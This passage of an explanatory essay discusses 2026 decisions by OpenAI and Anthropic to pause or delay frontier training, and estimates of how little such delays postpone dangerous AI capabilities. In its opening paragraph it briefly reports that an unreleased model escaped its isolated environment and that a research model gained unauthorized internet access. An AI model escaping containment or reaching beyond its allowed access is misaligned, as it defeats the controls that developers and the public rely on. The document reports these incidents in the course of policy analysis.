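Several companies' decisions in 2026 provide some evidence about what a developer can do alone. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also mentions early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. According to Constantin, the company's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to its computing costs. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

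On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company was not responding to an incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

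These decisions show that a company can slow down without its rivals agreeing first, but they are weak evidence that it could stop for a year. OpenAI's pauses followed security failures, so it may have been fixing a problem that threatened its own business. The dates also do not show that one company's restraint caused another's.

### What a delay of two or three days measures

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, used its model of AI progress to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's research continues while pretraining is delayed.

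This does not contradict Amodei. Anthropic gave up a major step in a commercial race for six weeks, which would delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days. A delay can set one company back commercially and still give the world very little extra time, as one would expect from Anthropic's collective-action argument.

However, the estimate leaves out the main purpose of the delay. Suppose six weeks of security work cuts the chance that someone steals the next model from 4 to 2 percent. That would be valuable even if the delay didn't change when dangerous capabilities arrived. The estimate also leaves out how well the company uses the time to improve alignment. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which could affect both the date and the risk.

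A date also doesn't measure how a delay affects other people's decisions. Rivals might match the delay, legislators might take the danger more seriously, and staff would learn how to pause a large project. The delay could also do harm if a rival sped up to exploit the gap, or if Anthropic rushed later to recover the lost time. Nobody has measured these effects, and they could easily outweigh two or three days in either direction.

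Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Because the wait recurs with every model, it has a larger effect. Lifland estimates that it would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four, if it continued throughout the period of rapid automation. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and that the 60-day wait Amodei would like the law to require would delay it by 126 days. They used the same model as Lifland, so the two sets of estimates are not independent. They say the delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

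Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time is needed to make the risk very small. Amodei thinks the right choices can do it, and that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as the United States needed to go to avoid losing.
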